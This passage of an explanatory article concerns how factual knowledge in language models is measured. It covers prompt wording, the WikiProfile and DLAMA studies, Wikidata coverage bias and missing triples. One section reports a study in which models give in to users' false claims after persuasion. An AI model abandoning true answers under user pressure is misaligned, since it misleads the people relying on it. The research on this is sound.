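A more cautious lower bound would count only the correct answers on hard facts. With OptiPrompt, that gives roughly 7,750 facts, or 23% of the test. This count excludes every easy fact that BERT knew, and it still depends on the hard facts being hard to guess, so it is only an estimate. A probe can also reduce guessing by balancing its answer options, as BEAR does.

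### One model, three coverage figures

Once a fact has several prompts, a tester has to decide how many of them must succeed before the model counts as knowing it. Suppose a tester asks a model for five facts about Douglas Adams in three wordings each, with these invented results:

| Fact | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| born in Cambridge | right | right | right |
| worked for the BBC | right | right | wrong |
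| went to Brentwood School | right | wrong | wrong |
| died of a heart attack | wrong | right | wrong |
| was 1.96 m tall | wrong | wrong | wrong |

If one successful wording is enough, four of the five facts count as known, and the model's coverage is 80%. If the tester averages over the wordings, the figure is 47%, because seven of the 15 answers are right. If every wording has to work, only the birthplace counts, and coverage is 20%.

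The 80% figure follows the logic of the lower-bound argument, since it forgives every prompt that fails. It is also the most generous to guessing, because each new wording is another chance to be lucky. A model that picked at random from ten plausible answers, independently each time, would get a fact right at least once in 20 wordings with a probability of

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Answers to similar prompts are not independent, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it shifts the figure in the same direction. Requiring a correct answer to every wording removes most lucky answers but not habitual ones. A model that outputs "heart attack" for everybody would be marked correct for Adams in all three wordings.

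Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, found a similar spread in BERT-large. They compiled ParaRel, a set of 328 wordings for 38 of LAMA's relations, and let the model choose only among objects recorded for the relation. The model answered correctly for 65.7% of the facts with at least one wording, 48.1% with LAMA's own wording, and 29.5% with every wording. Always giving the most common answer scores 23.1% even on the strictest measure, because the answer doesn't change with the wording.

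The BELIEFs benchmark later repeated the experiment with newer models and far more prompts. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, wrote five templates for each of 41 relations and used GPT-4 to expand each set to 100. Given an instruction but no examples, Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) scored 34.3% on average across prompts and 71.0% with the best template for each relation. For 87.6% of the facts, at least one prompt produced the correct answer.

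Most of that spread disappeared when the prompt began with four solved examples in the same wording. The average rose to 72.7%, while the share of facts that at least one prompt retrieved stayed almost the same, at 86.3%. Much of the original shortfall probably came from confusion about the task. The instruction asked for one word, but without examples Llama 3 gave a one-word answer only 16% of the time.

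Why two prompts with the same meaning should lead to different answers at all is less clear. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. Each layer of a model represents the prompt as a vector *h*. For two prompts with vectors *h*₀ and *h*₁, a standard approximation (a first-order Taylor expansion) gives

|difference in log P(answer)| ≤ ‖gradient at *h*₀‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖

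The gradient measures how sensitive the answer's log probability is to small changes in the vector. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the distance between the vectors of prompts that mean the same thing grew from near zero in the early layers to about 70. If the model merged these prompts, that distance would shrink towards zero, and so would the difference in its answers.

This explains why the answers can differ but not why they do, because the formula only sets a maximum. The approximation also works best when the vectors are close together. Liu and Chu provide more direct evidence. When they forced the two vectors to be identical at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to wording. They tested models of up to 4 billion parameters, mainly on multiple-choice questions.

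### WikiProfile: stored facts and recalled facts

The most detailed recent study of what models can recall, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), is based on the distinction between recalling a fact under some wording and recalling it under every wording. It distinguishes facts a model has not stored (empty shelves) from facts it has stored but cannot retrieve (lost keys), which ordinary accuracy treats alike. To separate them, the study introduces WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts with ten questions each, and tests 13 models from OpenAI and Google.

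WikiProfile's facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, not a knowledge graph. A language model extracted them, and Calderon and colleagues deliberately avoided triples so that the facts would not have to fit simple relations. The facts are still encyclopedic, but they are not limited to a list of relations. For example, one question is about the condition that left Erika Nordby without a heartbeat for two hours before doctors revived her.

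One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson founded the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Two of the ten questions about this fact test whether the model has stored it. They give the model the Wikipedia passage up to where Paterson's name appears and ask it either to continue the text or to answer a question about the bassist. Four questions test recall without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, one in words close to Wikipedia's and one more conversationally. The other two ask for the band instead, for example "Which band was formed by Bobby Paterson with three guys from Friends Again?" The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

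Each model answered every question eight times, and another language model graded the answers. The grade of a question is

*g* = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

The definitions follow from this:

- A model **encodes** a fact if *g* is above 0.5 on at least one of the two questions that include the passage.
- A model **knows** a fact if *g* is above 0.5 on all four recall questions.

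Calderon and colleagues measured knowledge both with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They always measured encoding without it.

| Model | Encodes | Knows without thinking | Knows with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
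| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded nearly all the facts, including between a quarter and a third of the total that they could not recall without thinking. A probe with quick answers and strict scoring would count all of these as gaps in the models' knowledge.

Like the LAMA scores, the encoding figures may include correct guesses, because a passage of about 100 words can narrow down the options considerably. Calderon and colleagues had a language model reject facts that were easy to guess from the passage, but they ran no equivalent of the random-weights test. The smallest Gemma model provides a rough check. It writes fluent English and was given the same passages, but it completed only 14% of the facts, so most of them are not obvious from the context. A larger model may still be better at guessing.

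The gap between encoding and knowledge also depends on how much stricter the definition of knowledge is. A fact counts as encoded if the model answers either of two questions correctly when given a helpful passage. It counts as known only if the model answers all four recall questions correctly, two of which ask about the fact in reverse. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each recall question, independently of the others, it would pass all four only 66% of the time.

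GPT-5 passed both forward questions for 83% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%, but it passed all four for only about 65%. Most graph-based probes ask only in the forward direction. By that standard, GPT-5 failed to recall about a sixth of the facts it had encoded, half as many as when it had to pass all four questions. Treating those failures as missing facts would still be a large error.

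Models failed more often on rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with long-tail facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. So when a strong model scores badly on obscure subjects, the problem may be retrieval more than storage. The explanation differs for smaller models, which also encoded far fewer of the rare facts. Every fact in the test comes from a Wikipedia article, so the results do not extend to subjects that hardly anyone has written about.

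Reverse questions show a similar split. Models were worse at naming the band from the bassist than the bassist from the band, but when the questions were multiple choice, most did at least as well in reverse, so they could recognise an answer they could not produce.

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts they did not encode. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has stored, because the questions need no chain of reasoning and the benefit is much smaller when the fact is not stored. They cannot completely rule out that thinking also helps the model work out answers from related facts. Probe results depend on how much time the model is allowed for thinking, so GPT-5's measured knowledge on WikiProfile can be either 62% or 84%.

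### Does rephrasing still matter?

Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between WikiProfile's two styles of question, one worded much like Wikipedia and the other conversational. One would expect a difference after ParaRel and BELIEFs. They ran 104 statistical tests, covering 13 models with and without thinking on four pairs of question types, and corrected for the number of tests.

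The tests compared overall success rates, and two wordings can have the same rate while succeeding on different facts. If one wording works for facts 1 to 7 in a list of ten and another works for facts 4 to 10, both score 70%, but they share only four successes. The finding therefore supports relying on a total score, but it is weaker evidence that a model will still get a particular fact right when the question is reworded. The questions were also unusually unambiguous. Each had a single answer, and an automated check with web search removed ambiguous ones. The check would have rejected LAMA's "[subject] is located in ___", because "Wales" and "Europe" can both be sensible answers.

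*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, September 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. The study tested 31 openly available models on prompts that contradict a fact the model has probably memorised. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. The model can answer "Warsaw" from memory or repeat "London" from the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement the same and varied the words that followed.

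The prompt's wording had a large effect. When the prompt ended with a plain question, the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 gave the memorised capital 0% of the time. This rose to 71% when the prompt ended with "The capital of Poland is", or the same words for another country, and to 95% with "Of course" in front. Models in several families shifted by 80 percentage points or more, while the much older GPT-2 models shifted by only 7 to 16.

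WikiProfile tests whether a question brings out a stored fact when the prompt doesn't supply an answer. In the capitals experiment, the model has two answers available, and the wording affects which one it uses. Fouilhé and colleagues also checked recall without the false statement, and models with at least 1.4 billion parameters named 85% or more of the capitals. Qwen3's score of 0% did not mean it had lost the stored answer, Warsaw. One possible explanation is that a statement followed by a question resembles a reading-comprehension exercise, in which the right answer is the one in the text, whereas "Of course" may suggest common knowledge. However, Fouilhé and colleagues say it remains unclear which features of the language cause the shifts.

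The false statement is probably the main reason for the contrast, but the studies also differ in other ways. Calderon and colleagues gave models complete questions with instructions on how to answer. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model raw text to continue, without the chat format that some of the models were trained on. They also used only one wording per relation in the test without false statements, so their results do not show how much the five wordings would differ in an ordinary probe.

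Ordinary probes do not contradict the facts they ask about. WikiProfile is therefore the better guide for a recent model asked clear questions, and it suggests that rewording will change the total score very little. A tester who gives bare templates to a model that only continues text should expect differences closer to the large ones in BELIEFs, at least when the prompt has no solved examples.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied what happens after a user persuades a model to accept a false answer. They first checked that the model knew the fact by requiring correct answers to both a question and a paraphrase of it. The eight small models they tested passed this check on only 1.5–20.9% of 1,500 questions. These low pass rates are not strong evidence of sensitivity to wording, because they do not separate questions a model got wrong in only one wording from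 those it got wrong in both.

In later stages of the experiment, Dutta and colleagues took 46 facts on which Meta's Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) had given in to the user and asked the same final question after different conversation histories. The model gave the true answer 16 times when the history contained the whole argument, and 42 times when it contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The model could still produce most of the true answers, but the conversation had interfered. The corresponding differences for two other models were too small to be statistically reliable.

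The wording of the user's false claims also mattered. Depending on the rewording, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model gave in anywhere from 22 points less often to 8 points more often than with a standard script. Rewording the question itself had much less effect. In a related test with 47 such cases, Llama 3.2 answered 24 correctly with the original wording and 29 with a new one, a difference that could easily be chance.

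## Audits of the graphs: which facts get recorded

A tester must still choose which facts to test, even if the prompts are perfect and the model makes no lucky guesses. Most probes test encyclopedic facts. This skew is unintended and results from a series of selections, most of which favour facts that a model is likely to know.

### From a Wikidata entry to a LAMA question

The Wikidata part of LAMA can include a fact only if its subject has a Wikidata entry. According to Wikidata's guidance, an entry must meet at least one of three conditions: it has a page on Wikipedia or a sister site, it represents a clearly identifiable thing that can be described from serious public references, or it fills a structural need in the graph. A school caretaker whom no publication mentions would normally meet none of them. A language model has probably learned nothing about the caretaker either, so the rule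 removes questions that the model would get wrong.

Wikidata launched in October 2012 as a central store of links between Wikipedia's language editions, so its early entries were the subjects of Wikipedia articles. Editors could not add statements until February 2013. Bots have since imported large amounts of data from elsewhere, and much of the graph no longer resembles an encyclopedia. Besides the "cites work" statements, Falquet and Aljalbout count 149 million that give an author's name as plain text and 34 million that link a work to its author's entry. Together, these three kinds make up 30% of all statements. Wikidata also has thousands of properties that only record an item's identifier in another database, according to *A Multi-Axial Mindset for Ontology Design Lessons from Wikidata's Polyhierarchical Structure* (2025), and a well-known item is likely to have tens of identifiers.

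Testers leave out nearly all of this material, which is sensible, because few people care whether a model can recite catalogue numbers. A random sample of Wikidata would not be a neutral test either. Much of it would be reference lists and library codes, on which a model would presumably do badly.

T-REx, the dataset from which LAMA takes its Wikidata facts, keeps only triples that a program could match to the opening section of an English Wikipedia article. Few Wikidata statements can be matched to Wikipedia text automatically. To build KAMEL, Kalo and Fichtel searched all of English Wikipedia and found 9.9 million distinct triples in 1,493 relations, about 0.6% of the number of statements Wikidata had by 2025. BERT was trained on Wikipedia, so its training data probably included the matched facts.

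LAMA then keeps 41 relations and at most 1,000 facts for each, which changes the mix of facts considerably. T-REx has about 732,000 usable triples for "country" and 9,000 for "capital", while LAMA has 928 and 703, and its scoring gives both relations equal weight. This raises BERT's score, because BERT is unusually good at capitals.

Finally, limiting each answer to one vocabulary entry favours common answers. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large did better when the answer occurred often in its training text, so the limit should raise the score. The frequency of the subject made no such difference. OPT-13b's much lower score on the same relations in KAMEL fits this explanation, but KAMEL's facts also come from a wider range of text, so the limit may not explain the whole drop.

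### How the selections changed the share of Western facts

Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *DLAMA*, measured one effect of this chain. They took 26 relations that involve people or places and counted the triples connected to any of 21 Western countries, through citizenship or location. The share was 57.1% in T-REx and 63.6% in LAMA. They suspect that the one-entry rule caused the increase, but their figures for individual relations point to a different explanation:

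| Relation | Western share in T-REx | Western share in LAMA |
|---|---|---|
| employer | 91.2% | 96.9% |
| administrative location | 57.7% | 79.9% |
| genre | 17.0% | 58.8% |
| country of origin | 81.7% | 47.4% |
| religion | 45.5% | 14.8% |
| all 26, every triple equal | 57.1% | 63.6% |
| all 26, every relation equal | 62.7% | 61.9% |

If every relation counts equally, T-REx is 62.7% Western before anyone filters the answers. The cap of 1,000 facts per relation gives relations nearly equal weight, because it shrinks huge ones such as "country", where Western facts are a minority. The cap can therefore account for most of the increase.

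The one-entry rule has large effects on individual relations, in both directions. The drop for "country of origin" probably occurs because "United States of America" is several entries long. "Islam" fits in one entry and is the answer to more than half of the "religion" questions in the English part of mLAMA, a multilingual version of LAMA. A model could therefore score above 50% on that relation by always guessing "Islam".

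### Testing models on what they have read

LAMA is a partly circular test of BERT, because BERT learned from Wikipedia and LAMA's facts are included because Wikipedia states them. Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences behind the Google-RE questions were probably in BERT's training text, and that BERT may simply have learned which names tend to appear together.

Their results include a rough check on how much reading Wikipedia helps. They tested two versions of ELMo with the same number of parameters but different training text:

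| Training text | T-REx | Google-RE | SQuAD | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion words of news | 4.7% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| 5.5 billion words of Wikipedia and news | 7.1% | 3.0% | 4.3% | 6.2% |

The version trained on Wikipedia did better on all three parts of LAMA that depend on Wikipedia, but no better on ConceptNet, which does not. All the scores are low, and the comparison does not isolate Wikipedia's contribution, because this version was also trained on seven times as much text. But if more text of any kind explained the gains, ConceptNet scores would probably have improved at least slightly.

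Choosing only facts that a model could have read, as KAMEL also does, makes sense for studying memory. A better way of learning would not help a model recall a fact that appears nowhere in its training text. But when a model trained on Wikipedia fails on a fact that Wikipedia states, the failure reflects how well the model learns or recalls.

This justifies interpreting a LAMA score as the share of certain Wikipedia facts that a model retained. It does not justify extending the score to facts outside the selection. For any domain,

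coverage = (share of true facts selected × score on those facts) + (share not selected × score on the rest)

A probe measures a model's score only on the selected facts. In a domain as broad as "the world", a very large share of facts is probably left out, and the model could score much lower on those.

The defence is also weaker for newer models. Wikipedia made up a large part of BERT's training text, but current models are also trained on news, forums, manuals and much of the rest of the web. A test could now include many facts that Wikipedia omits and still be limited to facts that appeared in the training text. Restricting a test to Wikipedia is convenient because the articles are easy to match with triples, but it is no longer necessary for a fair test.

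### Who has an entry in Wikidata

Most audits of Wikidata look at people, because citizenship and gender are easy to count. *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata* (Shaik, Ilievski and Morstatter, 2021) grouped the 50 most common countries of citizenship by region and compared each region's share of people in Wikidata with its share of the world's population. Europe accounted for 57.1% of the people in Wikidata and 8.8% of the world's population, while Asia accounted for 18.1% and 55.3%.

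Africa's share came out as 0.00%, almost certainly because only the top 50 countries were counted. Shaik and colleagues point out another limitation, which is that Wikidata includes people who have died. Comparing people from all eras with today's population is questionable because countries have grown at very different rates.

The most recent large audit, Kronk's *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026), used data on 6.5 million people downloaded in August 2026. Western Europe and North America accounted for about 53% of citizenship statements, compared with 14% of the world's population. Women made up 28.7% of the people with a recorded gender. Czech was a recorded language for 7.4% of people, presumably of those with any language listed, although only about 0.15% of the world speaks it. This skew probably comes mainly from a few diligent editors or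 one large import.

Kronk's figures describe what editors recorded, which can differ from the actual makeup of the people in the graph. Only 38% of the entries had a citizenship statement, and those entries averaged two statements each, so people with several citizenships count more than once. According to Kronk's statistical tests, the gaps are not random.

The finding on birthplaces shows how much this can matter. Kronk could classify 1.84 million birthplaces as urban or rural and found that 2.5% were rural, against a global baseline of 27.4%. But another 508,000 people had a birthplace that Kronk could not classify, often because its entry lacked coordinates. Kronk suggests adding coordinates for villages and small towns, which implies that many of the unclassified places are rural. If all of them were, the rural share would be

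(46,000 + 508,000) ÷ (1,843,000 + 508,000) ≈ 24%

Even that extreme assumption leaves rural births slightly below the baseline. Villages are probably underrepresented, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. Kronk also classified places by a modern map, so a village that a city later absorbed would count as urban.

It is even harder to tell which gaps are faults in Wikidata and which accurately reflect an unequal world. Kronk found no women among the Catholic priests, but a perfect graph would also show none, because the Church does not ordain women. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies of gaps in Wikidata. Gender was the gap studied most often, and the studies did not all agree. One found that Wikidata reflects the gender balance of the real world while Wikipedia exaggerates the imbalance.

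Some entries also contain little information. In *SQuIREL*, Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão (2026) score entries on six aspects of "richness", including references, qualifiers and the number of languages. Another aspect is how specific the statements are. Among paintings, a value that half of them share carries one bit of information, while a value that one in 1,024 has carries ten. In their analysis, 48% of Brazilian oil paintings clustered as low-richness stubs, compared with none of the French ones. The cause may lie partly outside Wikidata, for example in which museums publish their catalogues. Whatever the cause, a probe has fewer facts to draw on for the Brazilian paintings, so its questions will tend to be mostly about French art even if both countries have plenty of entries.

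### DLAMA: the same relations, different countries

The audits of Wikidata do not show whether the skew changes models' scores. Keleg and Magdy tested this by building DLAMA, a set of 78,259 triples that pairs Western countries with Arab, Asian or South American ones. They queried Wikidata directly instead of using T-REx, and took up to 1,000 triples per relation for each side of a pair. To favour reliable facts, they chose subjects with long Wikipedia articles in any of several relevant languages, so a subject with a long Arabic article and no English one could qualify. The model chose from a list of possible answers. Any recorded answer counted as correct, as did a broader correct one, such as "United States" for someone born in New York.

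For the Arab–Western pair, they compared the English BERT-base with arBERT, a similar model trained on Arabic:

| Model and prompt language | mLAMA | DLAMA, all | Arab facts | Western facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, English | 37.9% | 29.6% | 27.5% | 31.3% |
| arBERT, Arabic | 24.4% | 27.7% | 33.6% | 23.0% |

The English model leads arBERT by 13.5 points on mLAMA but by only about two on the balanced facts, and arBERT is ahead on the Arab facts. Much of the gap on mLAMA came from which facts were in the test, though someone who saw only those scores might have concluded that Arabic models are bad at storing facts.

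However, some of each model's advantage on its home region comes from guessing. When asked for a work's original language, arBERT chose Arabic for 31% of the Western works, and BERT-base chose English for 45% of the Arab ones. This habit inflates a model's score on its home region and lowers its score on the other.

On the Asian–Western pair, BERT-base did better on the Asian facts, with 38.3% against 31.9%. Most of this surprising lead comes from one relation, "country of origin", where the model answered "Japan" too often. It got 79.7% of the Asian questions right there and 4.3% of the Western ones. Without that relation, the scores are 35.0% and 34.1%. Balancing the countries made this easy to spot, but it didn't remove the effect of class priors.

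DLAMA is also limited by its source, Wikidata. Keleg and Magdy wanted equal numbers of facts for each side, but Wikidata had only 67 usable sister-city facts for the Arab countries and 468 for the Western ones. Every triple needed labels in both languages. All 20 relations came from mLAMA, so DLAMA corrects which countries the questions are about but keeps the same kinds of fact.

### Head-to-Tail: from popular subjects to obscure ones

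Another way to divide a graph is by popularity. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) wrote 18,171 questions for *Head-to-Tail*, covering films, books, academic research and the general contents of DBpedia. They ranked the entities in each source by views or votes where they had them, and otherwise by the number of recorded facts or works. They then split the ranking, from most to least popular, into a head, torso and tail, each with a third of the total popularity. The head is small because a few famous entities account for a third of the total. Among films and other titles, the head has 767 entries and the tail has 7.5 million.

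Each question template appeared equally often in all three parts, so obscure subjects did not get harder types of question. Models could answer "unsure". ChatGPT graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human graders on 98% of a sample of 840.

The best model in the study was GPT-4, which is now several generations old. On DBpedia it correctly answered 47.6% of the head questions, 36.5% of the torso questions and 27.3% of the tail questions. In one mistake, it named Chuck Palahniuk as the author of the 1996 book *Choke*, which is by Stuart Woods. Palahniuk wrote a later, well-known novel with the same title. WikiProfile shows that recent models also recall popular facts better than rare ones.

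The popularity of the relation had a less consistent effect. GPT-4 did better on common relations than on rare ones (42.9% against 36.8%), but ChatGPT did slightly worse on the common ones.

These results make it possible to see what happens to an overall score when the model's accuracy on each group stays fixed and only the weights change:

overall score = (head weight × 47.6%) + (torso weight × 36.5%) + (tail weight × 27.3%)

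| What gets equal weight | Head | Torso | Tail | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each popular subject, no others | 100% | 0% | 0% | 47.6% |
| each third of total popularity | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 37.1% |
| each entity in DBpedia | 1.3% | 15.8% | 82.9% | 29.0% |

Sun and colleagues report the middle figure because they used the same number of questions for each part. A uniform sample of DBpedia's entities would give about 29%, even though GPT-4's knowledge is the same in all three rows.

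The difference is larger for films. GPT-4 scored 59.3% on the head, 55.0% on the torso and 10.9% on the tail, an average of 41.7% with equal weights. The tail contains more than 98% of the people in the film database and nearly all of the titles, so GPT-4 would score about 11% or 12% on a uniform sample of either.

### Why the right weights are unknown

A "uniform" sample can be uniform over facts or over subjects, and the right weights depend on the purpose. The sizes of DBpedia's three parts suggest that Sun and colleagues measured popularity there by the number of recorded facts. If so, each part has about a third of the facts, and a uniform sample of facts would give roughly 37.1%, while the estimate for a uniform sample of subjects is 29.0%. Someone choosing a model for a general chatbot might prefer to weight by what users ask about, which would probably favour the head even more.

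The audits mostly agree that Wikidata has relatively more about Western people, and LAMA adds to this skew by selecting facts through English Wikipedia. Keleg and Magdy found 40% of DLAMA's Western facts in T-REx but only 18% of its Arab ones. The effect on scores depends on the model, as arBERT's results show, but most models would score lower on a test with more obscure subjects.

To correct a score for the skew, a tester would need to know how many true facts belong to each group, and there is no agreed count. World population is at best a stand-in, because true facts worth knowing need not be distributed like people. DBpedia's tail doesn't solve the problem either, because DBpedia's eight million entities come from Wikipedia. Suppose GPT-4 could answer 5% of questions about subjects that Wikipedia leaves out. Its overall score would be 17% if there were as many of those subjects as there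 are entities in DBpedia, and about 7% if there were ten times as many.

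## Missing triples: formal analysis and human checks

A graph has many missing triples even for the subjects it includes. These are true facts that its relations could express but nobody has recorded. Testers can't ask about these facts, and closed-world scoring counts them as errors when a model states them.

### How much is missing

*Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues, 2016) gives figures for missing facts in several knowledge graphs. In 2016, Wikidata named a father for only 2% of the people in it. DBpedia listed six of the 35 winners of the Dijkstra Prize, a computer science award. Freebase, a large graph that Google has since closed, had no birthplace for 71% of its people and no nationality for 75%.

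Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, provide later counts for Wikidata. For seven relations, they took the most common type of subject, such as people for "native language", and counted how many had no value at all:

| Relation | Statements | Subjects with no value | Rough share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| native language | 264,778 | 7,871,085 | 3% |
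| languages spoken | 2,148,775 | 7,090,119 | 23% |
| citizenship | 4,206,684 | 4,616,601 | 48% |
| developer | 42,379 | 29,349 | 59% |
| manufacturer | 123,036 | 31,239 | 80% |
| original language of a film | 337,682 | 70,669 | 83% |
| headquarters | 409,309 | 55,186 | 88% |

The last column is the number of statements divided by the sum of the two counts. This ratio is too high where subjects have several values each, as many people do for languages. Many citizenship statements were still missing in August 2026, when Kronk found one for only 38% of people.

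A knowledge graph may also record only some of a subject's values for a relation. Razniewski and colleagues describe a study that extracted the number of children from text for 86,200 people in Wikidata. Wikidata listed all the children for only 2.65% of these people. One likely reason is that most children of notable people are not notable themselves and have no entry to link to.

The survey also describes a comparison between DBpedia and statements that a program extracted from the English Wikipedia. DBpedia fully contained 18% of the statements and had no trace of 59%. Many of the absent statements did not fit any DBpedia relation, so they do not count as missing triples. But DBpedia could have expressed 29% of the statements exactly, so more than a third of those were missing.

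### Estimating what a graph lacks

The most direct way to deal with missing triples is to mark where the graph is complete. A completeness statement declares that the graph lists every true object for a given subject and relation, for example that Marie Curie advised the eight people listed and nobody else. A tester could then safely mark any other name wrong. Wikidata has a limited version of this. Its editors can state that a subject has no value for a relation, as they have for Angela Merkel's children. Razniewski and colleagues counted only 20,600 such statements among the graph's 1.2 billion statements.

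An expected number of objects is nearly as useful. If a biography says that Curie won 37 awards and the graph records two, then

completeness = recorded objects ÷ expected objects = 2 ÷ 37 ≈ 5.4%

Some graphs store the number of objects a complete list should have, in relations like "number of children", and programs can extract other such counts from text. If the count matches the number of objects recorded in the graph and those objects are correct, the list is complete.

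Without a count, one has to use indirect signs to guess whether a list is complete. A common rule, the partial completeness assumption, treats a list as complete if it has at least one object. This is safe for birthplaces but fails if a graph lists only one of Barack Obama's two daughters. Galárraga and colleagues combined this rule with other signs, such as whether the subject is popular and whether the list has changed between editions of the graph. They asked crowd workers which lists were complete, and a program learned rules that predict the workers' answers. According to Razniewski and colleagues, the combined method reached F1 scores of 90–100% on nine of the ten relations tested. The exception was "spouse", since little in a graph indicates whether someone married again.

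Whole entries can be missing too, and researchers have estimated how many using capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count fish. For example, if a biologist marks and releases seven fish from a pond, and 40% of the next day's catch is marked, the pond holds about 7 ÷ 0.4 = 17.5 fish.

Luggen, Difallah and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs*, treat edits to Wikidata as catches. They divide its history into 30-day periods and count an entry as observed in a period if at least one edit links it to another entry or changes such a link. The simplest of their formulas is

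estimated total = *D* ÷ (1 − *f*₁ ÷ *n*)

where *D* is the number of entries recorded, *n* is the number of observations, and *f*₁ is the number of entries observed in only one period. Suppose Wikidata has 900 lighthouses, and there are 3,000 observations, with 300 lighthouses observed only once. The estimate is 900 ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 1,000, so about 100 are missing. If editors had come across every lighthouse at least twice, the formula would conclude that none are missing.

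The method assumes that the class has a fixed size, that observations are independent and random, and that an entry's chance of being edited stays constant. The formula above also assumes that this chance is the same for every entry. Real editing is less regular. For example, when somebody imports a long list at once, *f*₁ rises sharply and the estimate becomes too high. Luggen and colleagues recommend the two variants that had the lowest errors overall, one of which caps *f*₁.

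The paper tested the formulas on eight classes that had an outside count, using Wikidata's history up to 2018. Six of them are shown here. The estimates are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's figures for how far the formula's result exceeded the recorded number in the last few months of that history.

| Class | Recorded | Outside count | Share recorded | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
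| Czech municipalities | 6,256 | 6,258 | 100% | 6,257 |
| skyscrapers | 4,222 | 4,669 | 90% | 4,700 |
| volcanoes | 1,273 | 1,500 | 85% | 1,370 |
| video game consoles | 144 | 184 | 78% | 150 |
| cathedrals in Mexico | 63 | 93 | 68% | 64 |
| mountains | 444,222 | 1,000,809 | 44% | 590,000 |

The estimate for skyscrapers is excellent, but the one for Mexican cathedrals missed nearly all of the 30 absent buildings. Editors had presumably worked on the same 63 entries repeatedly, so few entries were observed only once. An edit to an existing entry can't reveal a cathedral that nobody has added, whereas a biologist's second catch can include unmarked fish. The outside counts also have problems. The volcano count, for example, comes from a US Geological Survey page about active volcanoes, which may not match what Wikidata's editors count as a volcano.

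### What the gaps do to a score

The earlier formula for selected and unselected facts also works for recorded and unrecorded ones. If a graph records a share *c* of the true facts in some domain, and a model knows a share *a* of those and a share *b* of the rest, then

coverage = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*

A probe reports *a*. Suppose a domain has 1,000 true facts:

| | True facts | Facts the model knows |
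|---|---|---|
| recorded in the graph | 400 | 320 |
| not recorded | 600 | 180 |
| total | 1,000 | 500 |

Here *c* is 0.4, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.3. The probe's score is 80%, while the model's coverage is 0.32 + 0.18 = 50%.

Suppose the model states everything it knows about the domain, along with 100 falsehoods, for 600 statements in all. Closed-world scoring accepts only the 320 that the graph records, so measured precision is 320 ÷ 600 ≈ 53%. In fact 500 of the statements are true, so actual precision is 500 ÷ 600 ≈ 83%. The same gaps in the graph that make the model look more knowledgeable than it is also make it look much less reliable.

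A tester who knows *a* and *c* but not *b* can only set limits on the model's coverage, which is 32% if the model knows none of the unrecorded facts and 92% if it knows all of them. The gap between the limits is always 1 − *c*, the share of facts that the graph lacks, so a larger sample of recorded facts doesn't narrow it.

Examining the model's output narrows the possible range of coverage. The model generated 280 statements that the graph does not record. If its output includes every fact it encodes, coverage is between 32% (if all 280 are false) and 60% (if all are true). Someone then has to check how many of the 280 are true.

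In most domains *b* is probably lower than *a*, because famous facts are more likely both to be included in the graph and to appear often in the training text. The pattern can fail for a particular relation.

### Why better models can get lower scores

Missing triples also distort comparisons between models. Yang, Lin and Zhang prove this for ranking-based scores in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*. They studied programs that predict missing triples from the rest of a graph, but a cloze probe uses the same kind of score.

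One of their test questions was which sports were included in the 1956 Summer Olympics. The recorded answers were swimming and sailing. The program ranked both fifth, which is possible because the scoring, like LAMA's, removes other recorded answers first. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR), a common measure that averages 1 ÷ rank over the recorded answers, was therefore 1 ÷ 5, or 20%.

The four answers ranked above swimming and sailing were water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping. All four were part of the 1956 Olympics, but the graph didn't record them. Yang and colleagues also found canoe sprint and cycling further down the ranking. The program had lost most of its score because the graph was missing correct answers. With all eight sports counted as correct, six ranked first, canoe sprint third and cycling fourth, for an MRR of 82%.

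The general proof rests on a simplified model of the test:

- A question has *N* true answers, where *N* is more than one.
- Each true answer is missing from the graph with probability β.
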